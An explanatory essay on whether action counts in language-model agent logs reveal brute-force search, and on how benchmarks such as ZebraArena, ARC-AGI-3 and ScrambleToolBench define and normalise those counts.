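# Action counts as a measure of brute-force search in language-model agents

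## What an action count is, and why it might reveal brute force

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until it finishes the task or hits a limit. An action count is the number of actions it took. Developers log action counts alongside running time and cost, and some researchers also treat them as evidence of how the agent reached its answer. An agent can work out what to do or try one option after another until something succeeds, and a success rate does not distinguish the two. Trial and error should take more actions. If it does, the action count, which almost every log already contains, would distinguish reasoning from brute force.

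### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model outputs either a final message to the user or a request to run a tool, such as a shell command. If the output is a tool request, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a final message.

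Suppose a user asks such an agent to repair a date function that fails its test. The log might look like this:

| Turn | What the model requests | Result | Tool calls | Environment actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Save a three-step plan with the planning tool | Plan saved | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Open four files | Contents of the four files | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | Change one line of the date function | File saved | 1 | 1 |
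| 4 | Run the test | Test passes | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Nothing; the model reports the repair to the user | Run ends | 0 | 0 |

A turn is one response by the model, and it may contain no tool call, one or several. (Bolin uses "turn" for the whole exchange up to the final message, which can include hundreds of tool calls.) A tool call is one request to run a function. An environment action is one interaction that affects or queries the outside system, in this case the files and the test, and excludes the model's own thinking and note-taking. This short run therefore has five turns, seven tool calls and six environment actions, and "number of actions" could mean any of the three. The choice matters when agents differ in how they bundle their calls. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 made three library searches at once in 77% of the turns in which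 it searched, while a small Gemini model never made more than one call per turn. Counting turns would favour GPT-5.4 for bundling its searches, even if it chose them no better.

The harness is the software around the model. It passes observations to the model, carries out the model's actions and determines what information the model retains. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. An action count also reflects both.

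Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and produces, so a token total includes thinking as well as acting. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it responds. In some products it also affects tool calls. For the Claude models, lower effort means fewer tool calls, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Effort*. Changing the setting can therefore change a model's action count on the same task.

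### Brute force and inference from feedback

Brute-force search means trying options with little or no use of earlier results, whereas an agent that infers from feedback uses each result to narrow down what to try next. Brute force can be useful. Willison (2025), a software developer, noticed that a model with tools, a loop and clear success criteria can brute force many problems, and he presented this as an opportunity.

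A guessing game illustrates the difference. A player has to find a whole number from 1 to 1,000, each equally likely. A player who tries 1, then 2, then 3 needs 500.5 guesses on average and 1,000 at most. If the player learns after each wrong guess whether the target is higher or lower, guessing the middle of the remaining range rules out about half of it each time. With this method, k guesses are enough to find any number in a range of 2^k − 1. Nine guesses cover 511 numbers and ten cover 1,023, so the player needs at most ten guesses for 1,000 numbers, and about nine on average.

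Both players may hear the same answers, but the one who counts upward ignores them. The number of guesses distinguishes them well in this game. A player who takes more than ten was not halving properly, and a player who counts upward finishes within ten in only one game in a hundred.

A combination lock with 1,000 possible codes resembles this problem, but the lock only opens or stays shut, so a wrong code rules out nothing but itself. Whatever order a player chooses, the right code is equally likely to be anywhere in it, so every player who avoids repeats averages 500.5 tries. No player can do better without outside information, such as a hint that the owner likes birthdays. Taking 700 tries to open the lock is therefore no evidence that an agent reasoned poorly.

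With 1,000 possible codes, a total above 1,000 would show that the agent had repeated some. An agent that picks a code at random each time and forgets its earlier tries averages 1,000 tries, about twice as many as an agent that differs only in remembering its tries and avoiding repeats.

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers used step counts to measure competence before language-model agents existed. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, they have long compared methods by sample efficiency, which is how much interaction a method needs before it performs well.

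For robot navigation, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) recommended a score called success weighted by path length (SPL) in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*. A failed attempt scores 0. A successful one scores ℓ / max(p, ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the shortest path to the goal and p is the length of the robot's path. SPL is the average over all attempts. A robot scores 0.5 if it always arrives but travels twice the necessary distance, or if it arrives only half the time but takes the shortest path when it does. The group also wanted the robot to signal that it had finished, so that stumbling on the goal would not count as success.

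SPL is still a key metric in the field, according to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026), but it measures distance, not the number of actions. As *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out, a robot can pause or turn on the spot any number of times without lowering its score.

Chollet (2019) defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, relative to what a system knows beforehand, how much experience it gets and how far the new task departs from that experience. This definition alone doesn't justify counting actions, because a system can instead be efficient with data, time or computing power. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, applied the idea to actions by scoring agents on how many moves they make in unfamiliar games. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) credits this approach to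 Chollet's account, shortest-path algorithms and a reinforcement-learning paper from Josh Tenenbaum's laboratory. The later paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists as an advantage of the measure that it penalizes "brute-forcing".

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to ordinary tool calls. It reports the average number of tool-calling steps per task as a "proxy for the model's ability to navigate complex state-spaces without redundant exploration". With GPT-5.2, its method reduced the average from 6.78 steps to 4.21. The paper says older methods often fall into "trial-and-error" loops.

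### The inference, step by step

Spelled out, the argument from counts to brute force runs:

1. An agent that reasons gets more out of each action than an agent that does not.
2. So a reasoning agent needs fewer actions to complete a task.
3. So a high action count shows brute-force search.

The first premise is plausible and has some direct support. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) compared agents that thought at length and called tools sparingly with agents that thought briefly and called tools often. Over 70% of the first group's tool calls succeeded, and the second group did substantially worse.

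The second claim is at best true as a tendency. Hallie (2026) supports it in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, writing that on hard multi-step work a larger Claude model reaches the same quality in fewer steps than a smaller one.

But Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, found a case where acting more worked better. They ran a web-browsing agent, built on the small model Gemma 3 12B, on 62 tasks from the benchmark WebArena. Whenever the agent said it was finished, the harness prompted it to think again and let it keep acting. Runs got longer, and the success rate rose from 23% to at least 28%. Spending an equivalent amount of computation on longer thinking before each action, or on a vote among several candidate actions, gained less than 3%. The researchers argue that every extra action brings in new information, whereas extra thinking only reorganizes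 what the agent already has. However, too many prompts to check again could confuse the agent into abandoning correct answers. On tasks like these, the agent with the higher action count can be the one making better use of feedback.

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion does not follow from them alone. The second premise is that a reasoner needs fewer actions than a brute-force agent would on the same task, so interpreting a total of 700 requires knowing how many actions a reasoner would have needed. That number is at most ten in the number game and 500.5 on average at the lock. Even a total above that number shows only that something made the run long.

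A little probability makes this exact. The strength of a count as evidence is the ratio

P(count | brute force) / P(count | inference).

In the number game, a count of 700 has probability 1/1,000 for the player who counts upward and zero for the player who halves, so it rules out halving. At the lock, the same count has probability 1/1,000 for any player who avoids repeats. The ratio of the probabilities is 1, so the count does not change the odds. Nobody knows these probabilities for real tasks, but anything that makes long runs likely for a reasoning agent weakens a high count as evidence of brute force.

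An action count can be high for several ordinary reasons. The task may be hard enough to take anyone hundreds of actions. The environment may also give little information, like the lock or a program whose only error message is "failed".

The agent may also have a poor memory, often because of how the harness is designed. To save space, Shen and colleagues gave their agent only the three most recent page observations, along with its full list of past actions. Such an agent may have to reopen a page it read five steps earlier, and the action count doesn't distinguish those visits from aimless search. *Toward Efficient Agents*, a survey by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), similarly notes that agents that store and reuse past experience avoid redundant work and retries.

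Careful checking also raises the action count. Hallie writes that at higher effort, Claude reads more files, runs more tests and double-checks more of its work. An agent may do much of this when it already has a good idea of the answer, which is nearly the opposite of brute force.

The ToolGate comparison used GPT-5.2 throughout and changed the harness. ToolGate gives every tool a condition that must hold before the call and another that the result must meet, and it rejects whatever fails. On a second benchmark, these checks rejected about 29.4% of all requested calls, 17.6% of them before execution. Liu and colleagues credit the efficiency gain primarily to the checks. The fall from 6.78 steps to 4.21 is therefore weak evidence about the model's reasoning, because GPT-5.2 may have guessed as much as before while the harness rejected the bad guesses.

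### Four places where search can happen

A low count isn't reliable evidence of reasoning either, because an agent can search in ways the count doesn't include. In the lock example, the agent searches in the environment by trying codes on the lock, and each try is counted as an environment action.

An agent can also search in code or in a simulator. With a working software copy of the lock, it could try all 1,000 codes there and then enter a single code on the real one. Similarly, the winning entry in a 2020 competition on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of grid puzzles, solved about 20% of the private test by brute-force search over programs assembled from hand-written parts. In interactive tasks, an agent may first have to build the copy. *Schema* (2026) studies agents that discover how an unknown environment works by inferring a program for it.

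An agent can also search by brute force in its written reasoning. If the code is the answer to a riddle, the agent can test candidates against the riddle in its text before it tries one on the lock. Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, gave models mathematical and logical brainteasers and found that they sometimes used brute force in their written solutions even though a more creative route was available. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) used puzzle simulators to check the intermediate solutions in models' reasoning. On moderately complex puzzles, the models went through wrong solutions first and mostly reached the right one late.

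In this kind of search, failed attempts can stay in the text and influence the next one. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) analyses when this works better than drawing independent attempts.

Running independent attempts in parallel is also a form of search. At the lock, a thousand copies of the agent could each try one code. Anthropic's guide describes a common metric for such attempts, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of twenty does is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

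An action count measures only the search an agent does in the environment. An agent that found a lock's code by searching in a simulator, in its written reasoning or through a thousand parallel copies can have a successful run with one action on the real lock, the same count as an agent that deduced the code.

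## Deciding what counts as one action

Even when an agent does all its searching in the environment, its total depends on what counts as one action. Evaluators must choose whether to count turns, tool calls or environment actions, and must also settle smaller questions, such as whether to include failed calls. Benchmarks have made these choices differently, and some of these choices can reverse the order of two agents.

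### Turns and batched calls

In *Search More, Think Less*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a web-research agent called SMTL to split a question into parts and search for several of them at once. They compared it with two agents of similar size on BrowseComp, a test that asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. SMTL-100 and SMTL-300 are the same model with limits of 100 and 300 steps, where a step is one turn. The "total calls" column below is approximate because it multiplies the two averages.

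| Agent | Steps | Calls per step | Total calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMTL-100 | 60.4 | 3.5 | 211 | 44.6% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 75.2 | 1.0 | 75 | 43.4% |
| SMTL-300 | 150.7 | 3.7 | 558 | 48.6% |
| MiroThinker | 206.0 | 1.0 | 206 | 41.2% |

SMTL-100 took 20% fewer steps than Tongyi DeepResearch but made about 2.8 times as many calls. The paper's headline comparison is with MiroThinker, which took more than three times as many steps as SMTL-100 but made about the same number of calls.

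Some of this comes from how the developers set up the agents. MiroThinker can make only one call per round. Chen and colleagues partly selected for a low step count when they chose SMTL's training examples. They kept only examples that averaged at least three calls per step, and when several runs had succeeded on a task, they kept the shortest.

Counting steps is still useful for other purposes. Each step needs another response from the model, so fewer steps usually means a shorter wait. But a step count is a poor measure of how much the agent searched.

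Batching also changes how much an agent can learn between calls, because it chooses every call in a batch before seeing any of the results. In the number game, a player who halves the range with each guess needs at most ten guesses, one per turn. A player who makes three guesses per turn can split the remaining range into quarters, so k turns are enough for 4^k − 1 numbers. Five turns are enough for 1,023 numbers, but they can take up to 15 guesses. Both players use the best strategy for the number of guesses they make per turn, yet in the worst case the second takes half as many turns and makes 50% more guesses.

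Models differ a lot in how many calls they batch into one turn when the harness lets them choose. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, six models wrote programs with proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. At each turn a model could search a library of known results, submit an attempt to the checker, or do both. GPT-5.4 usually sent three searches at a time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent two in 82% of the turns in which it searched, and Gemini 3 Flash sent more than one in 8%. On unsolved problems, GPT-5.4 made an average of 21.0 calls over ten turns, Sonnet made 15.5, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 10.0.

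GPT-5.4 therefore looks like the heaviest searcher, but most of its calls were library searches. It submitted only 3.5 attempts in those ten turns, against 7.9 for Flash-Lite. Anyone who wants to know which model was guessing at proofs should look at the submissions, and on that count the order reverses. (GPT-5.4 also solved 60.3% of the problems within ten turns and Flash-Lite 14.2%.)

Papers on agents that act in parallel often report turns. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) plots success against the average number of interaction rounds per task, for an agent that can send several searches or tool calls in one round. *STT-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for tool use in changing environments, avoids the ambiguity by instructing the model to make exactly one tool call per turn, so turns and calls match apart from the closing message. The drawback is that a model trained to batch calls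 has to work differently from how it was trained.

### Whether looking counts

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines an action as a command, move or input that affects the state of the game. Tool calls, reasoning steps and retries inside the model do not count. This definition suits the games because the agent receives the new screen after every move and never needs a separate action to look at it. In the official test, each turn is also one action, because the harness carries out only the last action in each reply.

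Taken literally, the wording leaves out key presses that change nothing, such as a move into a wall. A count meant to measure brute force should include these presses, since an agent that ignores feedback will probably make many of them.

In most other settings, observing requires a separate action. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in a simulated computer system with 28 functions whose names are random strings. The agents have to work out what each function does by calling it. The functions return information and don't change the system, so a rule that counted only state changes would miss nearly all of the exploration.

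The same rule would give zero for the questions in *ZebraArena* (Zhao, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), because they change nothing in the puzzle. *ZebraArena* uses logic puzzles of the "who lives in which house" kind and withholds some of the clues, which the agent makes up for by asking the environment yes-or-no questions.

Counting only changes is a reasonable way to measure how much an agent disturbs a system. But it measures search badly in ordinary office or coding work, where an agent could open 400 files, edit one line and have a count of one.

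### Invalid calls and timeouts

Zhao and colleagues report total calls and valid calls, and they also measure how many calls are effective. A valid call has the right format and refers to things that exist in the puzzle. An effective call rules out at least one arrangement that was still possible. If S(C) is the number of arrangements that fit the constraints C known so far, call t is effective when

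S(C_t) < S(C_{t−1}).

The number of invalid calls is the total minus the valid calls, and it mostly reflects trouble with the interface. A valid but ineffective call is more informative, because every arrangement still possible gave the same answer to the question, so the agent could have deduced the answer without asking. The environment also converts each question to a standard form before answering, so that a repeated question isn't treated as new because of a capital letter or an extra space.

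However, effective calls are not necessarily clever. On a combination lock, trying a new wrong code eliminates one possibility, so an agent that tries every code in order makes only effective calls.

It is tempting to leave invalid calls out of the total as mere slips. In ScrambleToolBench that would be a mistake, because an agent that calls a function with the wrong inputs receives an error listing the right ones. Nine of the 28 functions take no inputs, and one call is enough to see what they do. The other 19 need one call to reveal the inputs and a second to use them. Toh and colleagues therefore put the cost of exploring the whole system at

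9 + 2 × 19 = 47 calls.

Without the errors it would be 28, and 19 informative calls would vanish from the record.

In one version of the test, each valid call has a 15% chance of returning a timeout message instead of its result. These timeouts don't count toward the agent's action budget, or toward the limit of ten actions after a trigger that some tasks impose. An agent that retries until it gets a result needs 1 / (1 − 0.15) ≈ 1.18 attempts per call on average, so counting the timeouts would raise its action count by about 18% without any change in its decisions.

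The exemption covers only the failed call. If an agent takes a timeout to mean it has the wrong function and goes back to exploring, the exploration counts, as it should.

Timeouts are harder to classify outside a simulator. When a script written by Claude waits about four minutes for a tool without an answer, the call fails and Claude typically retries it, according to *Programmatic tool calling*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation. But the first request may have taken effect before the reply was lost, in which case retrying a payment or a deletion would make two actions. The exemption is safe only where the environment's log shows that the first request had no effect.

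### Undo and reset

Some ARC-AGI-3 games have an undo command, which counts as an action because it is part of the action space and changes the state of the game. An agent that tries a move, looks at the result and undoes the move has taken two actions. The count would be one if undo were excluded, and zero if only the moves in the final path were counted.

Restarting a level also counts as an action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), which ran tests on the same games. ARC Prize's *Actions* states that once a game is over, the server returns an error for any command except a reset. In the 2026 study, a reset restarts only the current level, but in the interface that ARC Prize documents for developers, a second reset in a row restarts the whole game.

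Whether the earlier total carries over after a reset matters more than the one action spent on the reset. Suppose an agent makes 30 moves, loses, resets and then wins in 12. Its total is 43, including the reset. A counter that restarts with each attempt shows 12, the same as for an agent that won in 12 moves on its first attempt, and leaves out the trial and error that the count was supposed to measure. ScrambleToolBench guards against a similar loophole. An agent can skip a task and meet it again later, but the actions it has already used still count against that task's budget.

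### Many actions behind one call

A single tool call can contain any number of attempts. If the combination lock were a program, an agent with access to a command line could send this:

`for i in {000..999}; do ./lock $i && break; done`

The command tries the codes in order and stops when one works. The agent's log shows one turn and one tool call, while the lock receives up to 1,000 tries. With one more digit in each code, the lock would receive up to 10,000.

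Since 2025, several companies have made this way of working easier, mainly to save time and tokens. In *Code Mode*, a 2025 post for the internet company Cloudflare, Varda and Pai proposed turning an agent's tools into a programming library and having the model write code that calls them. Anthropic released a similar feature later that year. When Claude puts 20 or more tool calls in one block of code, this saves at least 19 passes through the model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*. Anthropic's current documentation includes a small trial-and-error loop, a script that checks three server regions in turn and stops at the first healthy one.

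These calls are easier to count than the attempts on the lock. Each time the script calls one of the developer's tools, it pauses, and the developer receives a separate record with a field that identifies the script. Anthropic also counts each call individually towards its rate limits. The shell loop produces no such record of its attempts unless the lock program logs them. A developer cannot force one call at a time, because the setting that disables parallel calls does not work with this feature.

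*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) documents a case from ARC-AGI-3. Its agent writes search routines in Python and sends whole sequences of moves to the game through a single function, `play()`. In one run through the 25 public games it cleared 143 of 183 levels. Its median action ratio on those levels was 0.77, where 1 would match the human baseline. In a second run the median was 0.68. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves in the game, so a sequence of twelve adds twelve to the total however the agent sends it. Counting calls to `play()` would add one. (The Python search itself is free under either rule.)

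A coarser tool has the same effect without any loop. A later Cloudflare post with the same main title, *Code Mode*, describes a server that gives agents access to the company's entire programming interface through two tools, one to search it and one to execute code. A job that once took a dozen differently named calls can now take a single "execute" call.

Even with an ordinary search tool, one search can return few results or many. When Chen and colleagues raised the number of web addresses returned per search from four to eight, SMTL-300's accuracy rose from 43.8% to 47.0%. They attribute the gain to each search providing more candidate evidence. An agent that gets twenty results per search may need fewer searches than one that gets four, but have just as many pages to sift through.

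Sub-agents also make it hard to decide what counts as one action. A parent agent can delegate part of a job with one request, and the sub-agent may then make forty calls that never appear in the parent's log. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* counts parent and sub-agent calls separately, so readers can see how the work was divided and still add up the total.

### One log counted four ways

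Suppose two agents get the same job. A program crashes when it imports a file of 500 customer records, because one of them is faulty. Each agent has to find the faulty record, delete it and complete the import. The log below is invented.

| Turn | What the agent does | Tool calls | Environment actions | Changes of state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Opens the error log, the program, the format guide and the records | 4 | 4 | 0 |
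| A2 | Searches the records for three kinds of formatting error; one search finds record 312 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A3 | Deletes record 312 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A4 | Runs the import, which succeeds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A5 | Reports to the user | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | Saves a plan in its notes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | Opens the records | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B3 | Runs a script that tests the records one by one and stops at the first failure, record 312 | 1 | 312 | 0 |
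| B4 | Deletes record 312 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B5 | Runs the import; the network times out before it starts | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B6 | Runs the import again, and it succeeds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B7 | Reports to the user | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals are:

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Lower count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 5 | 7 | A |
| Tool calls | 9 | 6 | B |
| Environment actions | 9 | 315 | A |
| Changes of state | 2 | 2 | Tie |

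Agent A batches its calls, so it uses few turns but many tool calls. Agent B runs its whole search in one script, so the search shows up only in the count of environment actions.

If B's script had instead halved the file repeatedly, as in the number game, it would have found the record in at most nine tests. B would then have taken at most 12 environment actions instead of 315. It would still have made six tool calls, so the tool-call count can't be used to distinguish blind search from good search for this agent.

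### A rule to fix before the runs

Anyone who picks the rule after seeing these totals can make either agent the winner. It is safer to write the rule down first. For someone looking for brute force, it could read:

1. Each interaction that reads from or changes the outside system counts as one action. A script that makes 312 tests adds 312, and a batch of four searches adds four.
2. The environment, or a wrapper around it, does the counting. The model's transcript is not enough, because it can show a loop as one line.
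3. Reasoning, note-taking and computation that never touches the outside system add nothing. Their tokens and running time go in a separate column.
4. Invalid calls count, and they also get their own column.
5. A failure that the environment's log attributes to the environment, and that had no effect, does not count. The retry does.
6. Undo and reset count as one action each, and the total carries over from one attempt to the next.
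7. The actions of sub-agents count towards the total of the agent that started them.
8. All the agents compared get the same tools, with the same number of results per search. Where that is impossible, the report describes the difference next to the totals.
9. Turns and tool calls appear beside the total, so that readers can see how much each agent batched.

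## Comparing the count with the fewest queries a task needs

An action count means little without a reference, as the number game and the combination lock showed. For some tasks, the designers know exactly what the agent has to find out, so they can compute the fewest queries it needs. If that minimum is right, dividing the count by it measures the agent's waste.

### ZebraArena's minimum

A ZebraArena puzzle has N houses and M attributes, such as the occupant's name, the colour of the house and the pet. Each value belongs to exactly one house, so (N!)^M arrangements are possible before any clues. Three houses and three attributes give 6³ = 216 arrangements. The full set of clues leaves only one. Zhao and colleagues remove at least one clue and at most half of them, so that several arrangements fit. The agent can ask yes-or-no questions about a fact (is the second house red?) or a relation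 (does the cat's owner live next to the red house?), and the answers are always true.

The minimum query count, K\*, is the number of clues removed. If a run has T calls and S(C_t) arrangements remain after call t, the measures are:

- inefficiency ratio = T / K\*
- effectiveness rate = effective calls / T, where an effective call rules out at least one arrangement
- information gain of call t = log S(C_{t−1}) − log S(C_t), averaged over the run

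Suppose two clues are missing and 12 arrangements fit. An agent makes six calls, which leave 6, 6, 3, 1, 1 and 1 arrangements in turn. Its inefficiency ratio is 6 / 2 = 3. Three of its calls were effective, so its effectiveness rate is 0.5, and its average information gain is (log 12) / 6.

Zhao and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on more than 2,000 puzzles. These are their results for medium-sized puzzles with four clues missing, where K\* is 4:

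| Model | Calls | Effective calls | Inefficiency ratio | Runs with fewer than 4 valid calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.9 | 7.4 | 3.71 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.4 | 7.5 | 2.10 | 0.6% | 98.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.9 | 6.1 | 2.22 | 13.9% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 5.7 | 1.79 | 16.8% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.8 | 6.3 | 3.94 | 12.7% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.7 | 3.5 | 1.43 | 39.9% | 32.4% |
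| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 4.2 | 2.00 | 7.5% | 11.6% |

GPT-5 solved about 99% of all the medium puzzles, and the paper's headline is that it did so with 70% to 270% more calls than K\*. The detailed results don't quite match this. When GPT-5 could ask both kinds of question, the excess on medium puzzles ran from 145% with one clue missing to 274% with three, and the lowest figure in any condition was 108%. (The abstract also puts GPT-5's accuracy on hard puzzles at 60%, while the detailed results for large puzzles give 93% or more.)

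GPT-OSS-120B has the lowest ratio in the table, but it failed two-thirds of the puzzles. It often stopped before asking four valid questions, and its reported accuracies imply that it solved 3% of the puzzles where it did so and 52% of the rest. Stopping early lowers both the inefficiency ratio and the success rate, so the ratio is only meaningful alongside the success rate.

Llama 3.3, by contrast, usually made enough calls, but many were redundant, and it came closest of the seven models to querying blindly. With one clue missing, it made 4.9 calls per puzzle, of which 1.2 ruled anything out, and solved 24% of the puzzles.

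The results for the two GPT-5 models are harder to interpret. With four clues missing, they made almost the same number of effective calls, but GPT-5 made another 7.5 that ruled out nothing. The ratio alone therefore makes the smaller model look like the better reasoner. GPT-5 may have made the extra calls before working out what followed from the information it already had, or to check its deductions.

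### Whether K\* is a fair minimum

An agent can finish in exactly K\* questions by asking about each missing clue word for word and hearing "yes" every time. But K\* is the number of questions needed by someone who already knows which clues are missing, and the agent doesn't.

Information theory gives a lower bound that doesn't assume this knowledge. If a yes-or-no question splits equally likely candidates into fractions p and 1 − p, the answer yields on average

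−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A yes/no question gives at most 1 bit of information on average, and it gives a full bit only when it splits the candidates in half. Singling out one of eight candidates takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so no strategy averages fewer than three questions, even if the designers removed only one clue and K\* is 1. An agent could ask "is it this arrangement?" and be right the first time, but the chance of that is one in eight, and going through the arrangements one by one takes 4.375 questions on average. With K\* at 1, an agent that asks the best possible questions would have an inefficiency ratio of 3 on this puzzle.

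*ECHO* (2026), which trains agents to ask informative questions, also gives halving as the optimal rule when the candidates are equally likely, the answers are reliable and every question takes the same effort. When some candidates are likelier than others, the best question depends on their probabilities, and splitting them into equal-sized groups may be a poor choice.

K\* can also be too high. If every missing clue is necessary, removing three leaves at least four possible arrangements: the true one and, for each missing clue, at least one that violates only that clue. If exactly four remain, two well-chosen questions can identify the true one, although K\* is 3.

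An agent can also guess, so K\* is not a strict floor for success, although runs below it mostly fail. The percentages that Zhao and colleagues report imply that GPT-5 answered nine medium puzzles with one clue missing without asking a valid question, and got six right. GPT-OSS-120B did the same on 139 small puzzles and got 65 right, about as many as it would by choosing between two arrangements at random.

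The information gains show how much of the measured inefficiency comes from the reference. Zhao and colleagues don't state the base of their logarithm, but it can be worked out from their results. GPT-5-mini solved every small puzzle with one clue missing, using 1.36 calls on average. Each puzzle started with at least two possible arrangements, so narrowing them to one took at least one bit, and the average gain per call must be at least 1 / 1.36 ≈ 0.74 in base 2. The reported average is 0.711, which is too low unless the model guessed on some puzzles. With natural logarithms the minimum is 0.51, which is consistent with the reported average.

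A yes-or-no question can gain at most one bit of information in expectation, which is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 in natural logarithms. An average over runs can be slightly higher, because a short, lucky run counts as much as a long one. Across the medium puzzles, GPT-5-mini averaged 0.69, GPT-5 0.55 and Llama 3.3 0.26. GPT-5-mini's questions were therefore about as informative as yes-or-no questions can be, even though it made twice as many calls as K\*.

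With four clues missing, GPT-5-mini averaged 8.4 calls with an average gain of 0.613, for a total gain of about 5.1. Dividing that total by 0.693 gives a rough but fairer minimum of 7.4 questions. Multiplying two averages probably makes this estimate slightly too high, but the fair minimum is still closer to seven than to four. Compared with a minimum of seven, GPT-5-mini made about 20% too many calls and GPT-5 made about twice as many as needed. GPT-5 still averaged 7.5 calls when the prompt announced a budget of four, which is also consistent with a minimum near seven.

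So the claim that GPT-5 wastes calls still holds, but the waste is roughly half what it appears to be when measured against K\*. For GPT-5-mini, most of the apparent waste comes from using K\* as the reference.

### Minimums an agent could reach

A bit count can itself be too optimistic, because the available questions may not split the candidates evenly. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) avoids both this problem and the one with K\*. In its games, the agent identifies a hidden target by asking questions from a fixed menu. For a set C of equally likely candidates, the smallest expected number of questions V(C) is 0 if one candidate remains, and otherwise

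V(C) = 1 + min over questions of Σ (|C_o| / |C|) · V(C_o),

where C_o is the set of candidates that remain after answer o. A computer can work this out for the smallest sets first and build up. With three candidates and questions that each single out one of them, V is 1 + 2/3 ≈ 1.67, slightly more than log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58.

The paper calls the average number of questions above this minimum the planning gap. The comparison is fair because the best strategy has the same menu as the model and has no extra information about the target. The paper, published in August 2026, finds that frontier models progress steadily towards the target but still ask avoidable questions.

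On short tasks, a large difference in the quality of queries may hardly change the count. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026), the task is to identify a hidden program by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs. A procedure that picked the most informative input guaranteed close to one bit per query, and random choice guaranteed about half as much. Yet the better procedure saved only about one query per run. Accuracy differed by at most six percentage points, because it depended mostly on whether the language model had proposed a correct program. An evaluator who saw only a few query counts from this test could easily mistake random queries for nearly optimal ones.

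*EA-Bench* (November 2026) uses a reference conceptually closer to K\*. The reference is the size of a certificate, the smallest set of facts that would settle the required output given the actual state of that instance. Someone who already knew the answer would need these facts to prove it. *EA-Bench* subtracts the certificate's size from the number of facts the agent requested. For the combination lock, the certificate is a single try with the right code, so even an agent that searched optimally would average 499.5 tries above the reference.

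A certificate works better when the agent can tell from the task which facts it needs, as with a form that lists its fields. *EA-Bench* usefully counts facts rather than messages, because an agent can ask for several facts in one message. It also keeps the sign of the difference, because a negative value can show that the agent stopped early or left something unresolved.

### A ratio that gives failures zero

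Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, extend the information bound to answers richer than yes or no. Their agents try inputs on a hidden mechanism, such as a cipher or an electronic circuit, and then have to predict its output for new inputs. If there are |H| possible mechanisms and each answer can take |Y| values, identifying the right one takes, in the worst case, at least

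⌈log₂|H| / log₂|Y|⌉ queries.

From this bound and from explicit strategies, they estimate a minimum T\* for each type of task and define an efficiency ratio:

η = T\* / turns used if the agent answers every test question correctly, and 0 otherwise.

On this measure, 1 is ideal and lower is worse, unlike ZebraArena's ratio, where higher is worse. Giving failed attempts a zero removes the advantage that GPT-OSS-120B gained by stopping early, but it also gives an agent that identified nearly the whole mechanism the same score as one that learned nothing.

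The theoretical minimum, T\*, is more realistic for some tasks than for others. For a cipher that always replaces a letter with the same other letter, T\* is 1, because a single message containing the whole alphabet reveals every replacement. Leading models often used ten or more turns to query single letters, and it's reasonable to call that wasteful. For a hidden eight-letter word from a list of about 5,000, T\* is also 1, because each guess returns one of 3⁸ = 6,561 patterns, which is more than the number of words. But no strategy can guarantee finding the word in one guess, and Yin and colleagues put the realistic minimum at two or three.

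Their figure for circuits is less reliable. For four inputs and eight gates, they estimate 10¹² possible circuits and derive a minimum of five queries. Their own formula gives 4.4 × 10¹³ circuits, which would raise the minimum to six. But the formula only sets an upper limit on the number of circuits, and many different wirings behave identically, so the true minimum could be below five. With minimums this small, an error of one or two queries changes the ratio considerably.

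A bigger problem is that the agents could not decide when to stop exploring. Each had a fixed number of turns, usually 10 or 20, and the test began only after it had used them all. With ten turns, every model that solved the simple cipher would score 1/10, however early it worked out the cipher. To compare models by efficiency, the benchmark would have to let them choose when to stop.

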